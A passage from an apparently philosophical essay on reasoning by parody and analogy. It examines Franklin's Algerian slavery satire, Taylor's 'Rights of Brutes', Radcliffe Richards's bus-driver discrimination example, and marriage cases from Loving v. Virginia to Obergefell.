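| Life after slavery | Jackson: Congress should consider "the disposal of them in case of emancipation". Smith: they would starve or plunder, and sending them to colonies abroad is a fanciful scheme. | They would beg or steal. If they settled in the wilderness, they would be too idle to work and too ignorant to govern themselves. |
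| Welfare | Jackson: despots rule the African kingdoms that the slaves come from, and slaves are much better off in America. | "Were they not Slaves in their own Countries?" Despots rule Spain, Portugal, France and the Italian states, and England forces sailors into its navy. |
| Scripture | Jackson: the Bible favours slavery from beginning to end, and St Paul expected the convert Onesimus to remain Philemon's slave. | The Koran tells masters to be kind and slaves to be cheerful and faithful. God has also given Muslims the whole world. |

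The arguments about labour and cost transfer almost exactly from Georgia to Ibrahim's Algiers. They permit people to go on enslaving others whenever their economy has come to depend on it and nobody can afford to compensate the owners, and both places meet those conditions equally well.

Elbridge Gerry, a congressman from Massachusetts, guessed that all the slaves in the southern states were worth about ten million dollars, and he thought Congress might compensate their owners out of its resources in the west. The Bill of Rights Institute's *An Atrocious Debasement of Human Nature* puts the number of slaves in the country at over 690,000, so Gerry was allowing roughly fifteen dollars a person, which was surely far too little. But even if Jackson was right that nobody could pay, nobody could pay in Algiers either, and no American thought that this entitled the Algerians to keep their captives.

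The parallel is weaker for the prediction about life after slavery, because a captured Spaniard could go home, while many slaves in Georgia had never lived anywhere else. Franklin has Ibrahim say that few of the captives would leave, which is hard to believe of kidnapped sailors.

A defender could also dispute the comparison of welfare, since it depends on facts about particular countries. Jackson took his facts about Congo and its neighbours from a book on social ranks by a Mr Millar. He could have answered Franklin that a French peasant was much freer than a subject of the king of Congo. Ibrahim's example of the English navy is a better match, because the navy did seize men and make them fight for small wages. But both speeches make the wrong comparison. Franklin's society was asking for freedom in America, so Jackson needed to show that slaves were better off than free Black people there.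 Fisher reports that he had claimed this in 1789, but stories about African kings are not evidence for it.

A slaveholder might say that Algerians enslaved free people, whereas he had only bought or inherited people who were already slaves. But buyers' money paid for the next raid, which weakens this defence. Some members of Congress also defended the slave trade. In a letter of 20 March, *To Benjamin Rush*, James Madison complained that the members from Georgia and South Carolina "plead for the lawfulness of the African trade itself".

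The appeal to scripture transfers least well. A Christian can hold that the Bible is a true revelation and the Koran a false one, and if he is right, that is a relevant difference. Franklin's parody gives him no reason to change his mind about either book, but it does show him how the argument sounds to someone who doesn't share his faith. The precepts Ibrahim quotes are also close to the advice to masters and servants in Ephesians, one of the texts Jackson told the Quakers to read. Elias Boudinot of New Jersey gave a reply that was harder for a Christian to dismiss. He said that the Gospel commands people to treat others as they would want to be treated, and that nobody who noticed this could use the Bible to defend slavery.

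### What survives if a premise does not transfer

Smith also argued that Black people were naturally inferior, and he read aloud from Thomas Jefferson's *Notes on Virginia* as evidence. This premise has no real counterpart in Ibrahim's speech. Ibrahim calls his captives "Christian Dogs" and thinks Muslims deserve more compassion, but he never claims that nature made Spaniards inferior.

Suppose Smith admits that all his other premises apply to Algiers and rests his case on race. The parody shows that those other premises aren't enough to justify slavery, even together, because they all hold in Algiers and slavery is wrong there. This doesn't refute him, but he now has to claim that race, added to those premises, makes slavery permissible, even if race wouldn't be enough by itself. He also has to explain why inferiority would count in favour of enslaving anyone, and he then faces the questions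 Lincoln asked about intellect.

Franklin also left out the argument that Congress had no power to act. The House largely accepted this argument, concluding in its final report that Congress could not prohibit the import of slaves before 1808 and had "no power to interfere in the emancipation of slaves" within the states. The parody does not answer it, but the argument concerns who may end slavery, so a person can accept it and still think slavery unjust. Jackson said that he did not mean to deny that slavery was "an evil habit". The Divan reasons similarly at the end of Franklin's letter, resolving that the injustice of enslaving Christians is "at best problematical", that the state's interest in doing so is clear, and that the petition must therefore fail.

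Historicus concludes from the resemblance that people with similar interests tend to form similar opinions. This is a different argument from the reductio. If slaveholders in Georgia and Algiers both believe what suits their financial interests, their confidence is poor evidence that they are right. Jackson could hardly make the same argument against the Quakers as a body, because he complained that they were "not at all interested in the event". He did accuse one of them, Warner Mifflin, of freeing his slaves out of fear of damnation, and Ibrahim says the same about Algerians who have freed theirs. But even if Mifflin was thinking only of his own soul, it does not follow that he should have kept his slaves.

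### Taylor's joke about animals

Two years later, Thomas Taylor, an English translator of Plato, used the same kind of argument against people who wanted to extend rights. Thomas Paine had published *Rights of Man* in 1791, and Mary Wollstonecraft had followed her own defence of the rights of men with *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* in 1792. Taylor answered both the same year with an anonymous satire, *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*.

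Taylor announced that he would prove the perfect equality of animals and human beings. According to the chapter summary in *Taylor's Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*, an online edition, he argues that God made all things equal and that animals possess reason. He infers that people should not eat them, and cites the ancient Greeks, Egyptian priests, Persians and Indians in support. By the last chapter, he is claiming that magpies are natural musicians, oxen are arithmeticians and dogs are actors. He leaves it to "some abler hand" to prove the equality of vegetables, minerals and clods of earth, so that people may overthrow government and hold everything in common.

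*A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes* (2008), a blog post named after the book, sets out the reasoning behind the joke:

1. Women can have rights only if animals have them too.
2. No animal has any rights.
3. So women have none either.

Taylor's parody has the same form as Franklin's. Each man takes his opponents' reasons, applies them to a new group, and expects readers to reject the result. But Franklin was answering people who defended the mistreatment of a group, to show that their reasons would also excuse mistreating Christians. Taylor was answering people who demanded better treatment for a group, to show that their reasons would require treating animals better too.

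Wollstonecraft could have denied the first step. She had written that human beings stand above animals because they have reason, and she claimed rights for women because they have it too. Taylor therefore needed to show that animals are rational, and his example of oxen doing arithmetic was not a serious attempt to do so. Singer (1986) gives a modern version of this reply in *All Animals Are Equal*, in which women should have the vote because they can make rational decisions as well as men can, whereas a dog cannot understand voting.

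Singer thinks this reply is correct but does not go far enough. He would also deny the second step, because he finds "nothing absurd" in applying the basic principle of equality to animals. He takes that principle to require equal consideration, which need not mean equal rights. It makes no sense to talk of a pig's right to vote, just as it makes no sense to talk of a man's right to have an abortion. Singer bases his own case for including animals on their capacity to suffer, which Taylor could have accepted.

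### Whether laughter is evidence

The reformer Henry Salt took Taylor's conclusion seriously before Singer did. His *Animals' Rights* (1892) cited Taylor's satire as a case in which "the mockery of one generation may become the reality of the next". Salt recalled that the House of Lords had jeered at Lord Erskine for asking it to protect animals. Yet in 1822, thirty years after the satire, Parliament passed Martin's Act against the ill-treatment of cattle and beasts of burden. Others have since taken up later items on Taylor's list. The blog post mentions the philosopher Paul Taylor, whose *Respect for Nature* (1986) counts every organism, plants included, as an individual pursuing its own good.

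Salt somewhat overstates how far people came to accept Taylor's mock conclusion. Martin's Act protected some animals from cruelty, but people could still own, work and eat them. Taylor's mock conclusion was perfect equality, and hardly anyone has accepted that. Opinion first changed on a much weaker claim, that people can wrong an animal and that the law should sometimes stop them. Taylor made any rights for animals look silly by attaching them to equal rights.

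A reader in 1792 who used common opinion as a test of absurdity would have gone wrong about women as well. Singer notes that many people thought Wollstonecraft's ideas absurd. One of them could have argued against Paine that if men have rights because they can reason, women must have them too, which is ridiculous, so men have no such rights. This argument is as good as Taylor's, and it would have convinced anyone who was surer that women lack rights than that men have them. A modern reader accepts that men have rights because they can reason, and concludes that women have them too.

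A change in opinion does not show that the later opinion is right, either. Some ideas deserve ridicule, and rights for Taylor's clod of earth may be one of them. In *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*, Anker (2004) returns to Taylor's satire to ask whether giving moral status to animals, plants and landscapes would eventually turn hard-won human rights into a joke. Someone who firmly believes in the rights of women can still worry that a status which everything has may no longer protect anyone in particular. This worry has most force against a view that gives everything the same status. Singer's principle excludes anything that cannot suffer or feel enjoyment, and it allows different rights for different beings.

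Franklin relied on his readers' opinions too. The members of a real Divan would probably have found Ibrahim's speech sensible. But an American who objected to slavery in Algiers could explain what was wrong with it by describing what happened to the captives, who could confirm the description. Taylor's readers laughed at rights for animals without needing a reason, and most of them ate meat and depended on horses. Their laughter was weak evidence against the idea. They would have had better evidence if they could have explained why an animal's pain does not matter, or why it matters but gives the animal no claim on anyone.

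The American parody *Why We Oppose Votes for Men* (Miller, 1915) gives five reasons to take the vote away from men, which the national suffrage association printed as a poster. Among them are that man's place is the army, that men will lose their charm if they leave their natural sphere, and that they are too emotional to vote, as their behaviour at baseball games and political conventions shows. An opponent of women's suffrage who denied that men are too emotional would have to explain why outbursts at a convention count for less than whatever he had noticed in women. Alice Duer Miller's book *Are Women People?*, which collects pieces from her *New York Tribune* column, includes a poem that stays even closer to the argument it parodies. It opens with a line from an anti-suffrage speech about the physical dangers that ladies would face at the polls. A mother who believes this then tells her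 son Willie, on his twenty-first birthday, that he must never go near the polls.

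## The women kept from driving buses: discrimination without a working justification

Alice Duer Miller made fun of people who noticed a weakness in women and overlooked it in men. In *Logic in the Foundations of Politics*, the philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards finds the same mistake in an argument about London buses. She thinks a critic needs no theory of justice to defeat the argument and has to settle hardly any facts.

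In Radcliffe Richards's example, London Transport in 1968 runs most of its buses with a driver and a conductor. It wants to save money by having drivers work alone, and it plans to retrain the conductors as drivers so nobody loses a job. All the drivers are men, and many of the conductors are women. The drivers object that women aren't strong enough to drive a bus. They eventually concede that women might manage the little buses, but not the double-deckers, and for a while their union forces the company to keep women out. Radcliffe Richards took the story from a book by Sheila Rowbotham and says she has treated it very freely, as an illustration and not as history.

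A rule can disadvantage a group without being unfair to it. London Transport would presumably also turn away people with epilepsy or weak hearts, people who are always drunk, and people who drive recklessly. Hardly anyone objects, because buses must be well driven and we know the dangers of letting such people drive them. The drivers who want to exclude women rely on the same principle. They say that buses must be well driven and that women are too weak to drive them well, so women must not drive them.

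Many women are strong enough to drive buses, so a critic could deny the premise that women are too weak. But Radcliffe Richards argues that the drivers' reasoning fails even if the premise is true. If a ban on women were the only rule about who may drive, it would let in weak men, and a principle about good driving cannot support that. London Transport presumably already had aptitude tests that anyone too weak to drive would fail, so the drivers must want to add their rule to the tests. If all women are too weak, they will all fail the tests, and the rule will keep nobody else out. The only people it could exclude are women strong enough to pass.

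Suppose, for example, that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, 800 of the men and 400 of the women can do the job, and the test identifies them without error.

| Who may drive | Capable men | Capable women | People who cannot do the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who passes the test | 800 | 400 | 0 |
| Any man | 800 | 0 | 200 |
| Any man who passes the test | 800 | 0 | 0 |

The sex rule by itself lets 200 men drive who can't control a bus. Adding it to the test only excludes 400 capable women. The drivers are right, in this example, that women are weaker on average, but that doesn't justify the rule. As with Lincoln's slaveholder, their reason also counts against some people like themselves, and if they restrict it to women, it no longer supports the rule.

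Radcliffe Richards thinks everyone would see the mistake if they had no stake in the conclusion. Suppose somebody proposed a special rule to keep chimpanzees out of universities because students must be able to read and no chimpanzee can. A literacy requirement would already exclude them. Her later article *Only X%* (2014) explains that John Stuart Mill had used the same argument about the professions in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). Mill wrote that it is "quite superfluous" to forbid women to do what they cannot do by nature. He also asked why, if women wanted to be subordinate to their husbands, men needed so many laws to keep them that way.

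The drivers are threatening to strike for this rule, and somebody would have to print new manuals and give up free time to demonstrate. A defender might say that an unnecessary rule does no harm, but that doesn't explain why anyone should go to this trouble.

When the test alone decides who is hired, only a third of the successful applicants are women. *Only X%* argues that such a figure doesn't show discrimination by itself, because unequal results can come from differences between the groups or their circumstances. One can still ask whether driving a bus takes as much strength as the test requires. Sangiuliano's encyclopedia entry *Discrimination* describes an employer who fires everyone under five feet ten inches and so fires more women than men. Philosophers call this indirect discrimination if the rule doesn't mention sex and the employer isn't thinking about sex. A test that required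 more strength than the job would be open to the same complaint, but the drivers' argument fails even if the test is perfect.

### Formal and substantial justification

Radcliffe Richards distinguishes formal from substantial justification. A principle formally justifies a policy if anyone who accepted the principle would have to adopt the policy, or at least would be allowed to. A substantial justification also needs the principle to be correct or acceptable. "Buses must be well driven" is an acceptable principle, but it doesn't formally justify a rule against women. The drivers could have said instead that Britain ought to be planning to rule the world, and that women must give up driving to breed soldiers. With the details filled in, this might formally justify the rule, but few people would accept the principle.

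The distinction resembles the one between a valid argument and a sound one, which is valid and also has true premises. But a valid argument can still fail as a formal justification, because Radcliffe Richards counts everything between the principle and the policy, including claims of fact, as part of the formal side. If the drivers' principle supports their rule only on the assumption that women have some weakness, and the drivers have no good evidence of that weakness, they have no formal justification.

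To justify a policy, its defender has to show that a principle is sound and that it supports the policy. A critic only has to refute one of these claims. If the principle doesn't support the policy, people who disagree deeply about justice can agree that the policy has not been justified, because they don't have to decide whether the principle is sound.

This matters only if the policy needed a justification. Radcliffe Richards imagines somebody sticking needles into a child while an onlooker reacts in horror. If the person with the needles answers "What's wrong with that?", he denies that he has anything to justify. If he answers "It doesn't hurt", he denies that the apparent harm is real, which she calls a negative justification. If he says that he is immunizing the child against smallpox, he admits the harm but appeals to something more important, which is a positive justification.

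Sticking needles into a child is therefore prima facie wrong, meaning wrong unless someone justifies it. Radcliffe Richards thinks the same is true of any policy that serves some people's interests better than the equal interests of others. The default is not to adopt such a policy, and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants it.

Mill, in *The Subjection of Women*, had complained that his opponents would not accept this burden. In other disputes, he wrote, whoever makes an assertion has to prove it, whether it is that someone committed murder or that the siege of Troy took place. He argued that people who would deny women a freedom that men have face a "double presumption" against them, because they oppose freedom and recommend partiality. Yet he expected readers to make him answer every argument for the existing arrangement, including those he had to think up himself, and then prove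 the arrangement wrong.

The burden of proof also affects disputes about facts. If a policy depends on a claim about women's abilities, its critics often need only show that the claim is open to doubt, which, according to Radcliffe Richards, is usually much easier than proving it false.

None of this would persuade somebody who thought that women's interests mattered less than men's. Radcliffe Richards accepts that her method needs at least a small moral premise. As evidence that people share it, she points out that the drivers never said men's interests came first, and neither did later defenders of such policies, however contorted their arguments became. This is reasonable evidence of what people are willing to say in public, but weaker evidence of what they believe, because, as she notes, a person who sees no need for a justification may still offer one to satisfy a critic.

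### Sex as a cheap proxy

Once the original argument has failed, somebody usually offers a better one. They say that perhaps some women can drive buses, but most can't, and testing them all would waste public money. Since sex is easier to see than strength, they argue, the company should use it as a proxy, or stand-in, for strength.

This argument can work. Suppose that London Transport needs only 300 drivers from the same pool of applicants. Sixty per cent of the applicants can do the job, so it would expect to test about 500 people to find 300 drivers. If it tested only the men, 80 per cent of whom can do the job, it would expect to test about 375. Excluding women would save about 125 tests, and everyone hired would still be able to drive.

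Radcliffe Richards agrees that an argument from efficiency could formally justify such a rule, but says that no version she has met has succeeded. People who use the argument rarely say how much efficiency matters. Drawing lots would be the quickest way to choose drivers, but nobody recommends it, so they have to say how much driving ability they would give up for how much time saved in selection. In the example, a company that wanted the best 300 drivers would lose any women who belonged among them. Defenders of the rule also need evidence that women who obviously couldn't do the job would fail to realize it and apply in large numbers. Even then, the company could save the time by asking every candidate to carry a sack of coke (the fuel) to the interview, which would weed out weak men as well as weak women.

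The proxy is easier to defend if the test makes mistakes. Suppose it passes 90 per cent of the people who can do the job and 10 per cent of those who can't. Then 740 men pass, of whom 20 can't do the job, and 420 women pass, of whom 60 can't. About 3 per cent of the men who pass are unfit to drive, compared with about 14 per cent of the women. With an accurate test, as in the original dilemma, a rule against women could exclude only competent drivers, but here it would also keep some unfit drivers off the road.

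However, the rule would turn away 360 capable women to stop 60 unfit ones, and a second test would do better. If the women took the test twice and its mistakes were independent, 330 would pass both times, and only 6 of those, less than 2 per cent, would be unfit to drive. A woman who had passed twice would therefore be a safer choice than a man who had passed once, so drivers who are content to work with such men cannot object to her on grounds of safety.

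Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, defends this kind of inference more generally. He calls judging what we can't observe from what we can a "universal cognitive strategy". Employers have a legitimate interest in how applicants will perform, and insurers may charge young drivers more because they make more claims. His standard for a fair computer scoring procedure is that its results should be equally reliable for each group. The bus test fails by this standard, since about 97 per cent of the men who pass are capable, compared with 86 per cent of the women. Giving women a second test raises their figure to about 98 per cent. The standard therefore gives the company a reason to take sex into account, but no reason to refuse women altogether. Hinsch also requires the burdens on individuals to be proportionate, and it is hard to see how saving 125 tests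 could justify refusing every capable woman the job.

A capable woman might protest that the company should judge her as an individual. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, discuss the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, on which people treat someone as an individual if they use all the relevant information reasonably available to them. A company that skipped a cheap strength test would fall short of this. But so would anyone who made a careless decision, and the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson objects that the definition turns a particular way of wronging somebody into a general duty to look at the evidence. On Eidelson's own view, the wrong lies in ignoring a person's autonomy, for example by treating crime figures for an applicant's racial group as settling how he will behave. Munch and Knudsen prefer to speak of ignoring people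 as agents. Both ideas fit predictions about crime better than predictions about strength, because a woman doesn't decide how strong to be. Beeghly, in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, argues that no version of the complaint adequately explains what is wrong with stereotyping. The case against the drivers doesn't rely on the complaint, because a cheap test of everybody's strength would answer their worry about efficiency.

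Proxies are easier to defend when nobody can test the individual. In *What makes discrimination wrong?*, a prize-winning student essay, de Font-Reaulx (2017) imagines a rich tourist who asks a local man which of two alleys to take. The man knows only that one alley is slightly quicker, and that most of the people in it belong to an ethnic minority with a much higher rate of violent crime. De Font-Reaulx argues that the local man ought to send the tourist down the other alley, even though the people in the quicker one lose a chance to earn some of the tourist's money. Whether or not this is right, the local man can't find out anything about the individuals in the alley, whereas London Transport can test a woman's strength by asking her to lift something.

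### Using the principle elsewhere

Radcliffe Richards adds a demand that is harder to meet. To clear themselves of discrimination, the drivers must appeal to a principle that they accept and act on in other cases. If a 40 per cent pass rate justifies barring women, it also justifies barring any group of men who do as badly, such as men over a certain age or under a certain height. She asks the reader to imagine bus drivers in 1968 holding indignant meetings and threatening to strike because the company's selection procedure was slightly inefficient.

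This is good evidence that the drivers care about something else, but someone else might use the efficiency argument honestly. An accountant at London Transport, for example, might propose to skip every group with a low pass rate, including short men and older men, and would meet the demand. Critics would then have to challenge the principle itself by arguing that saving money doesn't matter enough to justify turning capable people away.

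Munch and Steglich-Petersen (2025), in *Wrongful discrimination as biased discrimination*, argue that all wrongful discrimination shares the flaw of being biased. This account fits the drivers well, since they apply a standard of efficiency to women but not to men. Its implications for the accountant are less clear.

Even if an honest and accurate argument from efficiency lets a policy pass the formal test, the policy might still be wrong. In Sangiuliano's example, a restaurant owner would lose racist customers if he hired staff of a certain race. Race then affects his profits, but refusing to hire those people still seems discriminatory. London Transport would have the same kind of reason if passengers refused to board buses driven by women. Gardner, in *Discrimination* (2018), says that people should sometimes not act even on a valid reason, because they ought to exclude it from consideration.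 He thinks that societies and their laws can choose which reasons to exclude. Dorfman and Dagan, in *The Powers of Discrimination* (2025), also deny that statistical discrimination is innocuous.

### What a missing explanation proves

If the drivers have run out of arguments, nobody has justified their rule, but it may still be right, just as Alan may be right about the tenants after losing his argument with Ruth. Radcliffe Richards says that proving a policy unjustified, in the strong sense of showing it to be wrong, takes as much argument as proving it justified. She claims only that the default should stand until somebody produces a justification. If somebody found one after a hundred failed attempts, the policy would then be justified.

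She thinks people overlook this stage because, as soon as a critic refutes the drivers' reasoning, somebody says "oh but" and offers a different defence of the rule. The new defence may be worth hearing, but it isn't an objection to the refutation of the old one. In the meantime, London Transport has no good reason to keep women out, so it should let them take the test.

That conclusion depends on having a clear default. Radcliffe Richards admits that there isn't always one, because sometimes every option is bad in some way. A hospital with one kidney and two patients has to disappoint somebody, and doing nothing would also need a justification. The bus company does have a clear default, since it can drop the rule and keep the test.

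Repeated failure to justify a rule can also be evidence that no justification exists, depending on how hard people have looked. Suppose the probability that there is a good reason for a rule starts at 0.5, and that if there were one, the rule's defenders would have a 0.8 chance of finding it. If they fail, the probability that there is a good reason drops to 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17. If they had only a 0.2 chance of finding it, the probability drops only to 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44. The drivers badly wanted to keep their rule, which gave them a strong motive to find a reason for it, so their failure is fairly strong evidence that there isn't one.

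A conservative could reply that old customs often serve purposes that nobody can state, which would put them nearer to the second figure. Mill accepted part of this. He would have treated the custom of government by men as some evidence in its favour if people had also tried government by women and equality, and had chosen government by men because it worked best. But they had never tried the alternatives. He thought the subordination of women began with men's greater strength, and the law later turned a physical fact into a right. He also thought that failed arguments would not discourage people whose opinion rested on feeling, because the feeling is "always throwing up fresh intrenchments of argument". A long list of reasons for a policy may therefore show only how much people want to keep it.

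### Partiality that needs no justification

The default is open to question. A father who pays for his daughter's dental treatment, but not for that of a stranger's child with the same need, has favoured one of two equal interests. Most people would say he has nothing to justify. Perhaps the drivers were likewise only looking after their own group.

In a footnote, Radcliffe Richards treats favouring family and friends as something that people do justify, on the ground that it is best for everyone to give preference to those close to them. Critics may feel that this misses the father's reason. He pays because she is his daughter, and he may never have thought about what would be best for everyone. But a practice can need a justification even if the people who follow it don't have one in mind, as we notice when the practice does harm. If the father were a judge, he could not excuse a lenient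 sentence by pointing out that the defendant was his daughter.

Eidelson's account of respect allows for both cases. As Thomsen (2023) quotes it in *No Disrespect*, respecting people as equals means valuing their interests equally "absent good reason for discounting them". Being someone's parent is plausibly a good reason to spend money on her but a bad reason to shorten her sentence. Thomsen rejects the larger theory that disrespect is what makes discrimination bad, but he also distinguishes a moral reason against an action from a final verdict on it. There might be some reason against the father's choice, one easily outweighed by his relationship to his daughter. Someone who denies that there is any such reason will say that the default doesn't apply to families at all, and the bus argument doesn't refute that.

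Appealing to a basic preference for their own sex would not help the drivers much. They were deciding who could hold a job at a public company, not how to spend their own money or whom to befriend, so their position was closer to the judge's than to the father's. Women could also turn the same preference against the drivers, as Lincoln did with the rule about interest. A driver could accept this consistently, as some people accept an equally basic preference for their own species, but he could not then complain if women kept the jobs for themselves.

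Partiality has limits even within a family. Sangiuliano mentions a parent who disinvites a child from a family gathering because the child is gay. The parent can't answer the child's complaint by saying that people may favour those close to them.

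## Marriage law: interracial, same-sex and plural marriage

The bus drivers wanted a rule that excluded only women, but Virginia's ban on interracial marriage restricted both races. A white person and a Black person who married each other both committed a felony, punishable by one to five years in prison. White Virginians could therefore answer a reversal by saying they already accepted the rule for their own group.

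Mildred Jeter, a Black woman, and Richard Loving, a white man, married in Washington, D.C., in June 1958 and went home to Virginia, where they pleaded guilty to breaking the state's ban on interracial marriage. The trial judge gave them a year in jail but suspended the sentence on condition that they leave the state and not return together for 25 years. He argued that God had put the races on separate continents and so did not intend them to mix. By the same reasoning, white people should not have been living in Virginia.

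Virginia offered the U.S. Supreme Court a more careful defence of its ban on interracial marriage in *Loving v. Virginia* (1967). The Fourteenth Amendment to the Constitution promises everyone "the equal protection of the laws". Virginia's lawyers argued that a law meets this standard if it punishes members of each race to the same degree, which is known as the equal-application defence. They added that, since the ban did not discriminate, judges should ask only whether it had some rational basis and should leave any scientific doubts to the legislature. They also had a precedent from 1883, when the Court upheld an Alabama law with heavier penalties for unmarried interracial couples because both partners received the same punishment.

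The defence depends on how one describes the rule. "Everyone must marry within their own race" gives everybody the same instruction. But a white woman could marry Richard Loving and Mildred Jeter could not, and only Jeter's race explains the difference. The defence would also permit far too much, since it would let a state imprison friends of different races for eating together, as long as it imprisoned both.

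The Court rejected the defence. It held that a law which classifies people by race carries a "very heavy burden of justification" even if it applies to everyone, and that Virginia's ban had no legitimate purpose independent of racial discrimination. It noted that Virginia claimed to be preserving racial integrity but banned only interracial marriages involving white people, so Black and Asian people could marry each other. The state also counted people with a little American Indian ancestry as white, apparently to accommodate the descendants of Pocahontas.

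A state could have met this last complaint by banning every kind of interracial marriage. The Court ruled that out in a footnote, where it said that the racial classifications would be unconstitutional even if Virginia had wanted to protect the integrity of all races.

### From race to sex

Richard Baker and James McConnell, two men who had applied for a marriage licence in Minnesota, cited *Loving* in court four years later. In *Baker v. Nelson* (1971), the Minnesota Supreme Court replied that a restriction based merely on race is clearly distinct from one based on "the fundamental difference in sex".

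Race and sex differ, but the court had to explain why the difference matters to marriage. It said marriage uniquely involves having and raising children. Baker and McConnell pointed out that the state did not require opposite-sex couples to be able or willing to have children. The court answered that this made the law only "theoretically imperfect", and that the Constitution does not demand "abstract symmetry".

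Minnesota was using sex as a proxy for fertility, much as the bus drivers used it as a proxy for strength. Minnesota's proxy was easier to defend, because a fertility test would be far more intrusive than asking someone to lift a sack. But the state did not exclude women over 60, which it could have done without testing anybody. The court also did not explain how turning Baker and McConnell away would help anyone else to raise children. The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed their appeal in one line in 1972.

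The legal scholar Andrew Koppelman later developed the comparison with *Loving* into a detailed argument. Koppelman, in *Defending the Sex Discrimination Argument for Lesbian and Gay Rights*, gives the legal steps, and a newspaper article by Koppelman (2015), *Gender*, supplies the example of Anne, Bob and Charles. Together they run as follows:

1. A law classifies by race if what a person may do depends on that person's own race, even if the law applies to every race.
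2. In the same way, a law classifies by sex if what a person may do depends on that person's own sex.
3. Under a ban on same-sex marriage, Anne may marry Bob. Charles may not, though he could if he were a woman.
4. The ban therefore classifies by sex.
5. A state that classifies by sex needs an "exceedingly persuasive justification", and it cannot rely on generalizations about men and women that have exceptions.
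6. The usual reasons for the ban, such as claims about who makes a good parent, are generalizations with exceptions. The ban is therefore unconstitutional.

For the first step, Koppelman relies mainly on *McLaughlin v. Florida* (1964). Florida had made it a crime for an unmarried interracial couple to share a room at night, and the Supreme Court struck the law down because it treated such couples differently from all others. He also quotes an 1885 description of the crime of interracial marriage by a Virginia court. A Black man who married a white woman committed a felony, although neither being Black nor marrying a white woman was a crime in itself. In the court's words, "unless he is a negro he is guilty of no offense".

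The first four steps don't settle whether restricting marriage is justified. A rule requiring separate changing rooms for men and women also classifies by sex, and most people think privacy justifies it. So the main dispute is about the last two steps, where Koppelman has to show that the state has no comparable reason for restricting marriage.

Koppelman was replying to the philosopher and legal scholar Edward Stein, who noted in *Evaluating the Sex Discrimination Argument* that a handful of courts had accepted the argument, but raised several objections to it. One is that Virginia's law classified by race and harmed a race, whereas a ban on same-sex marriage classifies by sex and mainly harms gay people. Koppelman answers that the people Virginia sent to prison were interracial couples, so half of them were white. If we count only the people a law directly punishes, Virginia's law harmed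 both races equally. If we also count the insult to all Black people, we should ask whether the ban on same-sex marriage does similar harm to women. Koppelman thinks it does, because the taboo on homosexuality helps to keep men and women in their traditional roles. This claim is harder to establish, and he defends only a modest version of it.

Stein also objects that the argument misses the main wrong, since a gay man who cannot marry is unlikely to think of himself as a victim of sex discrimination. Koppelman agrees that this is a serious moral difficulty, but he thinks nearly every legal argument leaves out some of what is wrong with a law.

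In 2008 California's highest court struck down the state's ban on same-sex marriage but rejected the argument from sex discrimination. That argument later succeeded in employment law. As *Bostock and Textualism* explains, the Supreme Court held in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) that the federal ban on sex discrimination at work also protects gay and transgender employees.

### The reasons in Obergefell

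In *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry, and it overruled *Baker*. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, reasoned more as Ruth did when she argued from Alan's vote to the tenants' vote, and did not use Koppelman's argument. Kennedy began with marriages that everyone accepted, looked for the reasons the Constitution protects them, and argued that those reasons apply equally to same-sex couples. He gave four reasons: choosing whom to marry is part of personal autonomy; marriage supports a two-person union unlike any other; it protects children and families; and it is a keystone of the social order, with many government benefits attached to it.

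The states replied that the couples were asking for a new right to same-sex marriage, which had no basis in American history. Kennedy answered that the Court in *Loving* had considered the right to marry, not a "right to interracial marriage", and had asked whether Virginia had a good enough reason to exclude some people from marrying. He wrote that if only those who had exercised a right in the past could claim it, past exclusion would justify continued exclusion.

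Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, agreed that age alone does not justify a restriction. But he thought the earlier cases had removed barriers to marriage as people already understood it. Virginia had never defined marriage as a union of two people of the same race, so ending its ban changed the meaning of marriage no more than integrating schools changed the meaning of "school". This is a real difference between the cases, but a definition does not explain why marriage should take one form rather than another. Roberts's stronger claim was that voters, not judges, should decide whether to change the definition.

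### Roberts's question about three spouses

Roberts then turned the majority's reasons against it. If there is dignity in the bond between two men who choose to marry, he asked, why would there be less in a bond between three people? If children suffer because the law treats their families as lesser, why wouldn't the children of three parents suffer too? He added that plural marriage has deep roots in some cultures, so going from two spouses to three would be a smaller change than the one the Court had just made.

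Others had made the point before him. *Polygamy Illogic Strikes Again* (Corvino, 2006) quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wrote that the traditional definition of marriage requires two people and requires them to be of opposite sex. Krauthammer argued that if the second requirement is arbitrary, so is the first. *Is Three Still a Crowd?* (Justia, 2015) reports that Justice Samuel Alito asked at the *Obergefell* oral argument whether a state that lost the case would have any ground for refusing a licence to two men and two women. The couples' lawyers said that states have no institution of plural marriage. Roberts answered that these states had no institution of same-sex marriage either.

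Kennedy's four reasons do not all extend to larger groups equally well:

| Reason for protecting marriage | Does it cover three people who want to marry? |
|---|---|
| Personal autonomy | Yes, if all three choose freely |
| A two-person union unlike any other | No, but the Court never explains why the number matters |
| Protection of children | Yes, if the three are raising children |
| Social order and public benefits | Partly, since many of the benefits assume a single spouse |

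The second reason excludes plural marriage only because it contains the word "two". Unless somebody explains why the number matters, the restriction looks ad hoc. Roberts said there might well be relevant differences between same-sex and plural marriage, but the couples had not pointed to any. Kennedy came close to suggesting one when he wrote that marriages between two consenting adults of the same sex would not put anyone at risk of harm, but he did not say whether plural marriages would.

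### Logical and causal slopes

In a slippery-slope argument, someone objects to one step because another supposedly follows from it. Corvino (2005), in *Homosexuality and the PIB Argument*, distinguishes two versions with the example of Johnny, who wants to stay out past his curfew on Friday. His parents may fear that he'll ask again next Friday, then on other nights, and finally ignore curfews altogether. This is a causal claim that needs evidence about Johnny. Or they may think that any reason for letting him stay out this Friday is equally a reason for doing so every night. This is a logical claim, and it would be true even if Johnny never asked again.

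Either claim can be true without the other. Johnny's parents might let him go out one night because of a school dance. That reason applies to no other night, but he might still nag them until they let him go out on others. People can also accept a general principle for years without applying it to every case it covers, as most of Fitzhugh's fellow Southerners did with the Bible's approval of slavery.

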